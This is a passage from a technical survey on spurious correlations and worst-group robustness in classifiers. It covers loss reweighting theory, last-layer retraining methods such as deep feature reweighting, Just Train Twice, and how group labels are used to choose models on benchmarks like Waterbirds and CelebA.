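Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain assumptions, group DRO has the same problem even though it changes its weights during training. Their results cover any method that minimizes a weighted sum of losses, including methods that update the weights at every step.

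The proof is simplest for linear regression with squared loss. Each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, only one set of parameters that training can reach from a given start will fit all the labels. Training converges to those parameters whatever the example weights, which only change the path it takes. Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

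For regression, the result also holds for extremely wide, fully connected networks. After long training, a reweighted network's predictions approach those of standard training as the width grows. This requires that the example weights settle at positive values, the learning rate is small, and training continues indefinitely. For classification, linear models provably tend to the maximum-margin boundary. The proof does not extend to wide networks without regularization, because their parameters grow without limit and the network stops behaving like the linear model that approximates it.

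They have a result for regularized networks in regression. If the training loss still falls below a small value ε, predictions differ from those of unregularized standard training by at most about √ε. A penalty must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the example weights can make a real difference. In the experiment with six digits, all three methods reached the same solution with an L2 penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, their solutions stayed different and the training loss stayed above zero.

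It is uncertain how far these theorems apply to ordinary networks, because extremely wide networks, unlike those in the benchmarks, barely change their internal features during training. The collapse on CelebA and CivilComments fits the theory, but Hill and colleagues saw a mild decline with upweighting on Waterbirds, which suggests that fitting all the data doesn't always remove the benefit.

### Why the early benefit is real

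Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, calculate how weights change the order in which a network learns. They replace its internal features with freely trainable vectors and use squared loss. Half of the classes are common, with R times as many examples as the rare ones. With standard training, the model first learns to tell the common classes from each other, then common from rare, and finally the rare ones from each other. The last distinction takes √R times as long as the first, or 3.2 times for R = 10. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, the slowest takes only

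$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt{R}+1}$$

times as long as the fastest. This is 1.13 for R = 10 and never exceeds 1.41. Both methods end at the same solution.

A small experiment with two common and two rare handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Standard training separated the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183, while weighted training had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The theory covers imbalanced classes with no spurious feature, so it explains why rare examples have more influence early in training but does not show that a network will learn the core feature during that time.

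### When the argument applies

The argument is strongest for a large network that trains for many epochs on a small dataset until its loss is close to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning may end before then, as the experiment with BERT suggests. In a single pass over a large dataset, each example affects training once, in proportion to its weight, and the network cannot memorize it over repeated passes. Weights should therefore keep their effect, although none of these experiments tested single-pass training.

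Noisy labels preserve the effect of example weights only if the model cannot fit those labels. Byrd and Lipton's network fitted the flipped labels too, so its data remained separable. A smaller or strongly regularized model would have to make some errors, and the example weights would again influence which ones.

Strong regularization can itself increase reliance on spurious features. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied unweighted linear regression on inputs with a core part and a spurious part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replaced the core part with an unrelated one, such as a truck instead of a boat on the same blue background, and calculated how closely the output still followed the original label. With enough data to determine all the parameters and no regularization, the expected reliance was zero. Adding an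 L2 penalty introduced reliance, and the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lay in a range where a stronger penalty increased it. Tuning regularization by average loss could therefore make a model rely more on the spurious part.

Changing the loss function can also keep weights effective. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail of the usual classification loss with one that falls as 1/m^α, where m is the margin. Weighting an example by w then acts like dividing its margin by w^(1/α), and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow. They tested this on imbalanced pictures of cats and dogs and on 2% of CelebA, and kept training the networks after they reached 100% training accuracy. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy, but test accuracy was up to 9 points higher with the weighted new loss than with weighted cross-entropy. Weights can therefore still help in some networks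 that fit all their data. However, the exponential tail cannot be the only reason weights stop working, since Zhai and colleagues' regression result uses squared loss, which has no such tail.

More recent theory also suggests that weights can matter. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) derives an error bound that gets worse when training examples represent unequal shares of the population. Reweighting can remove this penalty, but standard training can sometimes compensate if it runs long enough to reduce the loss further. The bound concerns average error, so it gives no guarantee for the worst group. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines weights in models with too few parameters to fit all the training data, which can happen when developers retrain only the last layer.

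## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

Retraining only the last layer can reduce a network's reliance on a spurious feature because the network has often learned the intended feature as well.

### What a biased network has learned

The earlier layers of an image classifier such as ResNet50 turn an image x into a list of numbers z, called features, and the final linear layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features. If the classifier misclassifies waterbirds on land, its features may contain too little information about the bird, or the final layer may give too much weight to the background.

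Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between these two possibilities. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths. They tested the networks on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

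| Training images whose background matches the bird | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without exceptions to the spurious correlation recognized birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data, so its features must contain information about the bird. The score for a full image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For a waterbird in a forest, the bird and the background shift the score in opposite directions, and the background can have the larger effect.

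Retraining the last layer can help even when the original network fails completely on the worst group. In one experiment with coloured handwritten digits, colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images. The network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but retraining the last layer raised it to 80.4%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on data without the correlation.

### Deep feature reweighting

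Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the full training set with the standard loss. This step needs no group labels.
2. Run a held-out set with group labels through the network, record the features that enter the final layer, and rescale each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Balance the held-out set by group subsampling.
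4. Discard the old final layer and fit a new one to this balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, step 4 is a logistic regression on the balanced set B:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\, w\cdot z_i}\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

The last term penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This matters because there can be more features than examples. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each balanced set has 532 images for 2,048 features. The strength of the penalty, λ, is the only setting to tune.

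The next table compares worst-group accuracy across methods, with the group DRO scores taken from earlier work.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| New last layer, fitted to balanced training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| New last layer, fitted to balanced held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
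| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

With held-out data, the method came close to group DRO or beat it on every benchmark except MultiNLI, even though group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MultiNLI.

Reusing training data gave worse results, especially on CivilComments, probably because the network already fits those examples and their features don't reveal the mistakes it makes on new ones. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers left the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only to fit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments, compared with 80.7% and 58.0% when they reused training data in the ordinary way.

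Retraining more of the network on the small balanced set did not help. Training a new last layer gave 93.1% on Waterbirds in this comparison, while training every layer from scratch on the same images gave 35.6%.

The method also takes little compute. The network processes each image only once, and training a new last layer then takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for 1.2 million images. Tuning group DRO requires retraining the whole network for each setting.

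### Two versions without group labels in the held-out set

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried balancing only the classes. They split each dataset at random, trained a network on 95% of it and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both stages. This gave substantially higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments than training the network on all the data. They called the gain a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data and no group labels, even for choosing the model. The gain was puzzling because the groups were as unbalanced in the 5% as in the rest.

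Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's own mistakes to find minority examples. They train the network on 80% of the training set and run the remaining 20% through it, since its mistakes on new examples fall mostly in the minority groups. If the network gives the correct class of example i a probability of p̂_i, the example's weight is

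$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_j}}$$

Here β_y is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in class y, which balances the classes. The inverse temperature γ controls how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples, and γ = 0 leaves only class balancing. Suppose γ is 4 and two examples belong to the same class. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 for one and 0.9 for the other, the first gets about 16 times the weight of the second, because e^(4 × 0.7) ≈ 16.

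The researchers then refit the last layer with these weights. A penalty on its distance from the old last layer limits the damage to the majority groups:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_i \mu_i\, \ell_i(\phi) + \lambda\|\phi-\hat{\phi}\|_2^2$$

where φ stands for the new layer's parameters and φ̂ for the old ones.

On Waterbirds, a γ of 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to balanced. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. On a pneumonia dataset where the proxy was the source of the chest X-ray, worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%. The method added an average of 6% to training time, whereas Just Train Twice took about three times as long as standard training. Qiu and colleagues still used group labels in the validation data to choose γ and λ.

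CelebA shows the limits of inferring groups from mistakes. The network does poorly on blond women as well as blond men, and the women outnumber the men by 16 to 1 in the training set, so they receive much more of the total weight. With weights based on the true groups, the same procedure reached 86%. The researchers then trained a separate neural network to find the best weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Other methods that reweight data using only predictions and class labels probably face the same limit.

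### Why retraining helps

Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, tried to explain the "free lunch". Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which a network late in training gives all examples of a class nearly the same features. The majority group would dominate each class's average, and the final layer would fit that average. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so refitting on them might lead to a maximum-margin boundary that treats the groups more equally, as theory predicts under some conditions.

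They measured collapse by comparing how much features vary within classes and between them:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\, \Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here K is the number of classes, the Σs are covariance matrices and † marks a pseudoinverse. A value near zero means the classes have collapsed. For BERT on CivilComments, the matrices would need 425 GiB of memory, so the researchers estimated the trace from products with random vectors, which needed less than 4 MiB. The measure did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

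The evidence also did not support the maximum-margin part of the hypothesis. The new last layer had not reached the maximum-margin boundary even after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin in the held-out set also poorly predicted its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. These correlations come from only three random seeds, so the slow convergence is the stronger evidence.

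The researchers then tested whether group balance explained the gain. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the held-out examples to the networks with standard training. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. A retrained network scored about as well as one trained entirely on data with the held-out set's ratio. Across the ratios, the two scores' correlation averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.80 on MultiNLI, and about 0.75 on CelebA.

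The same held for the benchmarks' natural group sizes, where retraining without class balancing on a held-out set with the same proportions as the training set was no better than standard training. Hill and colleagues therefore attribute the 2023 gains to other causes. On CelebA and CivilComments, class upsampling had weakened the original networks, which left more room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. This doesn't obviously explain the result with the 95% and 5% split, because LaBonte and colleagues describe both parts as equally unbalanced. Automatic feature reweighting fits the explanation more easily, since its weights make the held-out set more balanced.

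Class-balanced retraining could still match the worst-group accuracy of the best class-balanced network, even if the original network had used a poor balancing method, such as class upweighting on CelebA. This suggests that the collapse in worst-group accuracy late in training mainly affects the last layer and leaves the features usable. Retraining did not help on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced and standard training beat every version of class-balanced retraining.

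### Loss weights for a small held-out set

Loss weights still matter when the last layer cannot fit every held-out example. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar calculate the best weights for this case. They assume two classes whose features form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, and a last layer trained with squared loss. For d features, n₊ examples of the rarer class and n₋ of the other, their formula for the rarer class's weight simplifies to

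$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{2n_- - d}{2n_+ - d}$$

while each example of the common class has a weight of 1. The usual choice is n₋/n₊, which is the limit of this formula when there are many more examples than features. With 200 rare examples, 800 common ones and 200 features, the usual weight is 4 but the best weight is 7. If d is at least twice n₊, no finite weight equalizes the two error rates, and the rarer class should get as much weight as possible.

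In this theory, weighting also does better than subsampling. If each class centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the formulas give an error of 5.5% on both classes with the best weight, and 9.1% with subsampling. But the theory covers unbalanced classes, not unbalanced groups. When Hill and colleagues balanced the groups in CelebA's held-out set, subsampling consistently did better than upsampling or upweighting.

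Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on real images, including CelebA portraits with and without straight hair. Most features added little information, so they set d to the number of principal components that explain 99% of the variance, which was only 3 for CelebA. With 20 held-out portraits, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and accuracy on the worse class was much higher with the formula's weight. With 1,000 portraits, the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best weight.

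### Whitening the features

Another approach changes the scale of the features before fitting the last layer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear classifiers fitted to a network's frozen features. Such a classifier usually has a penalty on large weights. A direction in which the features vary widely can separate the classes with a small weight, so the penalty favours it. If λ_k is the variance along the k-th principal direction and v_k is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, the penalty is proportional to

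$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The penalty for using a direction with 100 times the variance is therefore one hundredth as large. If the background produces more variation than the bird, the classifier tends to use the background. Whitening removes this advantage by centring the features, rotating them to their principal directions and dividing each by its standard deviation. Small variances are hard to estimate from limited data, so the researchers use an estimator that adjusts them.

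They also analysed a version of Sagawa and colleagues' toy model of core, spurious and noise features. Suppose the spurious attribute matches the label 90% of the time, and the core and spurious features each have a standard deviation of 0.1 around their means. In the limit of large samples with even more noise features, the core feature contributes about 46 times as much to the whitened classifier's score as the spurious one, whatever the spurious feature's original scale.

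On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no rescaling and by 23.6 points over standardization. Deep feature reweighting uses standardization, which rescales each feature separately. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding it to deep or automatic feature reweighting helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI.

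Whitening needs no group labels and no knowledge of the proxy, but it relies on the spurious feature being among those that vary most. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be such a feature, and that a model may need these words to judge how two sentences relate.

### When the features are missing or mixed

Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the earlier layers discarded or never learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this to only 53.9%, little better than guessing. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, a network without pretraining reached 85.0% after retraining.

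A new last layer on top of ImageNet features scored 88.7% on Waterbirds, even though the rest of the network had never trained on that dataset. Much of the method's success on Waterbirds must therefore come from pretraining, and the good results on grey backgrounds don't show that a network can learn to recognize birds from Waterbirds alone.

A network is also more likely to miss the intended feature when that feature is hard to learn and the proxy is perfectly reliable. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle was the intended target, but in training the digit always matched it. After the last layer was retrained on balanced data, the network identified the vehicle no better than one originally trained only on digits and retrained the same way, which reached 61.4%. When coats and dresses replaced the vehicles,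 retraining worked well, but the network originally trained only on digits also reached 92.1% after retraining. A high score after retraining therefore does not prove that the original network had learned the intended feature, since general-purpose features may be enough for an easy task.

In other cases the network has the features, but retraining the last layer can only partly change how it uses them. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

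A single feature can also respond to both the intended target and the proxy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested deep feature reweighting on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images for the held-out and test sets.

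| Group | Accuracy with standard training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The lowest score rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but false alarms for benign lesions without a patch rose from about 6% to 22%. The 98.6% figure may be inflated, because every malignant image with a patch was a composite and the new layer could have learned to detect signs of pasting.

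Le and colleagues then examined what each feature responded to, using heat maps that they caution may be inaccurate. Retraining had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, which removed many features that responded to the patch. But some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch instead when there was one. A linear layer can't separate these two responses, although it could offset the patch's influence if another feature responded only to patches.

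*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) proposes a possible remedy, which is to give the new layer features from earlier in the network as well. Most of the features selected in its experiments still came from the deeper layers. There is little theory to predict when a network will learn both the intended feature and the proxy, and Hill and colleagues list this as an open question.

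## How much group information each method needs

Group DRO needs group labels for every training example, deep feature reweighting needs them only for a held-out set, and other methods need even fewer. A developer can use group labels to fit a model, or only to choose among trained models by comparing their worst-group accuracy on validation data. Many researchers who say a method needs no group labels still use them to choose the model.

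Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's errors to guess which training examples belong to minority groups. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, train a network on a few group labels and use it to estimate the rest. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* introduces selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which needs class labels for a few examples on which two models disagree. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use no group labels, even to choose settings. The table gives the published worst-group accuracies in per cent.

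| Use of group labels | Method | Group-labelled Waterbirds images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting on all training data, choosing on validation data | Group DRO | 5,994 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Fitting and choosing on a held-out set | Deep feature reweighting | 1,199 | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| | Spread Spurious Attribute | 1,199 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Fitting and choosing on a few examples | Spread Spurious Attribute | about 60 | 87.1 | 86.7 |
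| Choosing only | Just Train Twice | 1,199 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| | Automatic feature reweighting | 1,199 | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| | SELF | about 600 | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| None | Class-balanced last-layer retraining | 0 | 92.6 | 73.7 |
| | Evidential Alignment | 0 | 92.2 | 84.4 |

The Waterbirds scores overstate how well methods with few or no group labels perform. SELF, Evidential Alignment and class-balanced retraining all fit the last layer to half of the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced, and balancing them required knowing the backgrounds. The CelebA scores better show what these methods achieve without group information, because blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and the validation set.

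### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice assumes that a network learns the proxy before the intended target. If so, a network that stops training early classifies most examples by the proxy, and its mistakes fall where the proxy is wrong. The developer trains a first network for T epochs and collects the set E of training examples that it misclassifies. A second network then trains with those examples repeated λ times:

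$$\min_\theta\; \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs. With longer training, that network can memorize the minority examples, which then drop out of the set of examples it misclassifies.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, these gains closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues tuned standard training more thoroughly for the 2021 comparison, and the lead over it nearly vanished.

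The error set only roughly identifies the minority groups. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. The published rates imply that another 27% of the set were landbirds on water and 53% were waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified many of the waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class. When they removed them from the set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so the method seems to work partly by balancing the classes. Replacing each image in the set with a random one from the same group left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 86%.

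The set also has to stay fixed. Updating it every 10 epochs while the second network trained gave 77.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% when it was updated every 50 epochs. An older method, which always concentrates on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, reached only 75.9%. Waterbirds on land never made up more than about 10% of the examples it emphasized.

Automatic feature reweighting also relies on the proxy being learned early, since it gives more weight to examples that a trained network predicts poorly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, work out conditions under which this assumption identifies the right examples. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let Q be +1 if the proxy points to the correct class and −1 if it does not. Suppose that after some standard training the features φ(x) satisfy

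$$y\,\phi(x) = u + Qv + \xi$$

where u represents the intended target, v the proxy and ξ noise, with u and v perpendicular. If the classifier's direction is αu + βv, with α and β positive, the margin of an example is

$$\alpha\|u\|^2 + Q\,\beta\|v\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

Examples that contradict the proxy therefore have margins 2β‖v‖² lower on average. If the noise is always smaller than β‖v‖², ranking by margin separates these examples perfectly from the rest. If the network has not learned the proxy, v is close to zero and the ranking contains no information about it. Inputs and class labels do not always determine the groups, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

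ProME splits the training data at the median margin and trains the network to perform equally well on both halves. Only 5% of Waterbirds training images show a bird on a mismatched background, so even if all of them fell in the lower half, they would make up only 10% of it.

The order of learning also varies between datasets and training setups. In the SELF experiments, the early model sometimes had a high worst-group accuracy that fell as training continued, notably on CivilComments. Such a model's errors do not reliably identify the minority groups. Yet Liu and colleagues' error set for CivilComments contained 96.9% of the worst group, so whether the assumption holds does not depend on the dataset alone.

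### Spreading a few group labels

Spread Spurious Attribute can start from a few examples with group labels. The developer must have named the proxy, and a network must be able to recognize it in the input. The method does not assume that the network learns a particular feature first.

The developer first trains a network to predict the value of the proxy, such as land or water. The network trains on the correct value for examples with group labels, and on its own prediction for the others whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. The developer repeats this several times, leaving out a different part of the data without group labels each time, so that the network estimates values only for examples it has not trained on. The developer then combines these estimates with the class labels to assign every training example to a group, and trains a new classifier with group DRO. The examples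 with true group labels serve as validation data.

A single confidence threshold would favour the majority groups, because the network becomes confident about them sooner. Nam and colleagues therefore fix the threshold for the smallest group, g_min, and choose each other group's threshold so that

$$|L_g| + |U_g| \;\le\; |L_{g_{min}}| + |U_{g_{min}}|$$

L_g is the set of examples with true labels in group g, and U_g is the set that the network confidently assigns to that group. The researchers tried this on CelebA with group labels for 993 validation portraits. They used about half of these to train the network, including only four blond men. With one threshold for all groups, each group contributed between 712 and 45,897 examples, and the network recognized 67.8% of blond men as men. With a separate threshold for each group, each contributed between 501 and 716 examples, and the figure rose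 to 75.7%.

The estimates were thus wrong for about a quarter of blond men, but the final classifier still had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. With labels for the whole validation set, Spread Spurious Attribute matched or nearly matched the researchers' own runs of group DRO on all four benchmarks:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Spurious Attribute, 5% of validation labels | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
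| Spread Spurious Attribute, all validation labels | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO, training and validation labels | 89.2 | 88.5 | 76.6 | 69.1 |

If the proxy is known, labelling a few hundred or a few thousand examples may be almost as useful as labelling the whole training set.

### Labels where two models disagree

SELF reduces the need for class labels as well as group labels. The developer trains a network and keeps a copy from early in training. Both versions classify an unlabeled held-out set, and annotators supply the correct class for examples on which the two disagree. The developer then fine-tunes the existing last layer on these examples. Twenty labels can be enough, and the experiments never needed more than 3% of the held-out set's class labels.

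Fine-tuning on examples where the early and final versions of a model disagree works if disagreements are more common in the minority groups. Either version may be more accurate on those groups, as long as their predictions differ there. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar support this with experiments and a theoretical analysis. They also tried fine-tuning on misclassified examples, but disagreements generally worked better. Disagreements can also be found without the correct labels, which are needed to identify mistakes.

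Compared with class-balanced last-layer retraining, SELF raised worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 83.9% on CelebA and from 64.7% to 70.7% on MultiNLI. It made little difference on Waterbirds and was slightly worse on CivilComments (79.1% against 80.4%). SELF still uses group labels for half of the validation set to choose its settings, although the researchers found that 1% of those labels was enough.

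### Choosing the model

In the 2021 comparison, Idrissi and colleagues also chose settings and stopping points by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows the effect on worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Selection by worst-group accuracy | Selection by average accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
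| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Standard training with group labels only in the validation set (73.5%) beat group DRO with group labels only in the training set (65.6%). Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for choosing the model. The comparison is somewhat artificial for group DRO, because a developer with group labels for the training set could set some aside for validation. The finding is a bigger problem for Just Train Twice, which is meant to avoid group labels in training but did worse than standard training when the validation set had none either.

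Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method, Just Train Twice. When they tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. This tuning typically led to weaker L2 regularization and longer training, the conditions under which example weights lose their effect.

Choosing a model takes far fewer labels than fitting one. With group labels for 119 validation images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds. With half as many labels, its score fell to 76.0%, probably because such a small sample contains only six or seven waterbirds on land. On CelebA, 993 labels worked as well as the full set of nearly 20,000.

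Some researchers replace worst-group accuracy with a measure that needs no group labels. Ye and colleagues use worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. This works well on Waterbirds because the backgrounds are balanced, so each class's accuracy is the plain average of the accuracies on its two groups. But on CelebA, blond men are only 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only six points of accuracy on the blond class. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) instead computes worst-group accuracy from groups the model has inferred. The paper reports that this can select a good model even when some of the inferred groups are wrong, but the measure still depends on the groups being roughly right.

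### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have begun to state how each method uses group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) marks whether a method uses them for training, for tuning and early stopping, or not at all. The ProME paper also distinguishes fitting on validation labels from using them only to choose a model. ProME trains the main network without group labels, then fits a new last layer to group-labelled validation data. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average of 87.0% is 3.1 points above the best earlier method with the same access to labels.

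Those validation labels appear to account for most of the method's performance on Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage, including one without the term meant to equalize performance between the two halves of the data. Worst-group accuracy across the four versions ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was refitted, and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. After refitting, the version without the term scored slightly higher than the full one. Fitting the last layer to group-balanced training data gave 73.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.5% for validation data. On CelebA, which has many more minority examples in training, the scores were 87.6% and 89.4%.

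The same paper lists XRM, which uses no group labels at any stage. It infers groups and then applies group DRO. XRM scored 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments. Its average was 0.3 points below that of group DRO with true labels. These figures come from separate papers with different procedures, so the comparison is only approximate.

Evidential Alignment also avoids group labels throughout. Ye and colleagues train the last layer to produce a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes, and calculate its uncertainty as

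$$u(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(e_k(x)+1\big)}$$

They then retrain the layer on class-balanced data, giving correctly classified examples a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of u. They describe this as giving more weight to uncertain mistakes. But under the published formula u can never exceed 1, so a mistake never counts for more than a correct prediction. It is unclear, then, why the method did so much better on CelebA than plain class-balanced retraining (84.4% against 73.7%). On MultiNLI it reached 74.5%, above the 70.8% listed for deep feature reweighting. The CivilComments comparison is less informative, because the table's 69.3% for Just Train Twice comes from the sixteen-group version, while its 81.8% for deep feature reweighting comes from the four-group version.

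POTER, which weights examples by their fit to a reference distribution, performed almost as well without group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 90.9% on Waterbirds with group-labelled validation data and 89.3% with class labels alone. The class-label version uses the whole validation set as its reference, so it too benefits from that set's balanced backgrounds. The paper therefore limits the claim to validation data that resemble the test data.

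At the other extreme, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses group labels for all the training data. The method adds a penalty to group DRO that discourages the classifier from using differences between groups of the same class. Worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 76.8% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments. When the researchers removed one group of coloured digits from training, worst-group accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for group DRO, so detailed labels can help even with a group that has no examples to reweight.

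The size of the improvement on Waterbirds depends on which group DRO result is the baseline. Park and colleagues' method beats the 78.6% they list for group DRO, a figure from an earlier benchmark study, by 12.6 points. It scores slightly below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues originally reported for group DRO.

### Why benchmarks rank methods differently

Methods can rank differently on different datasets even when they are tuned identically. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and was negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied surroundings. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

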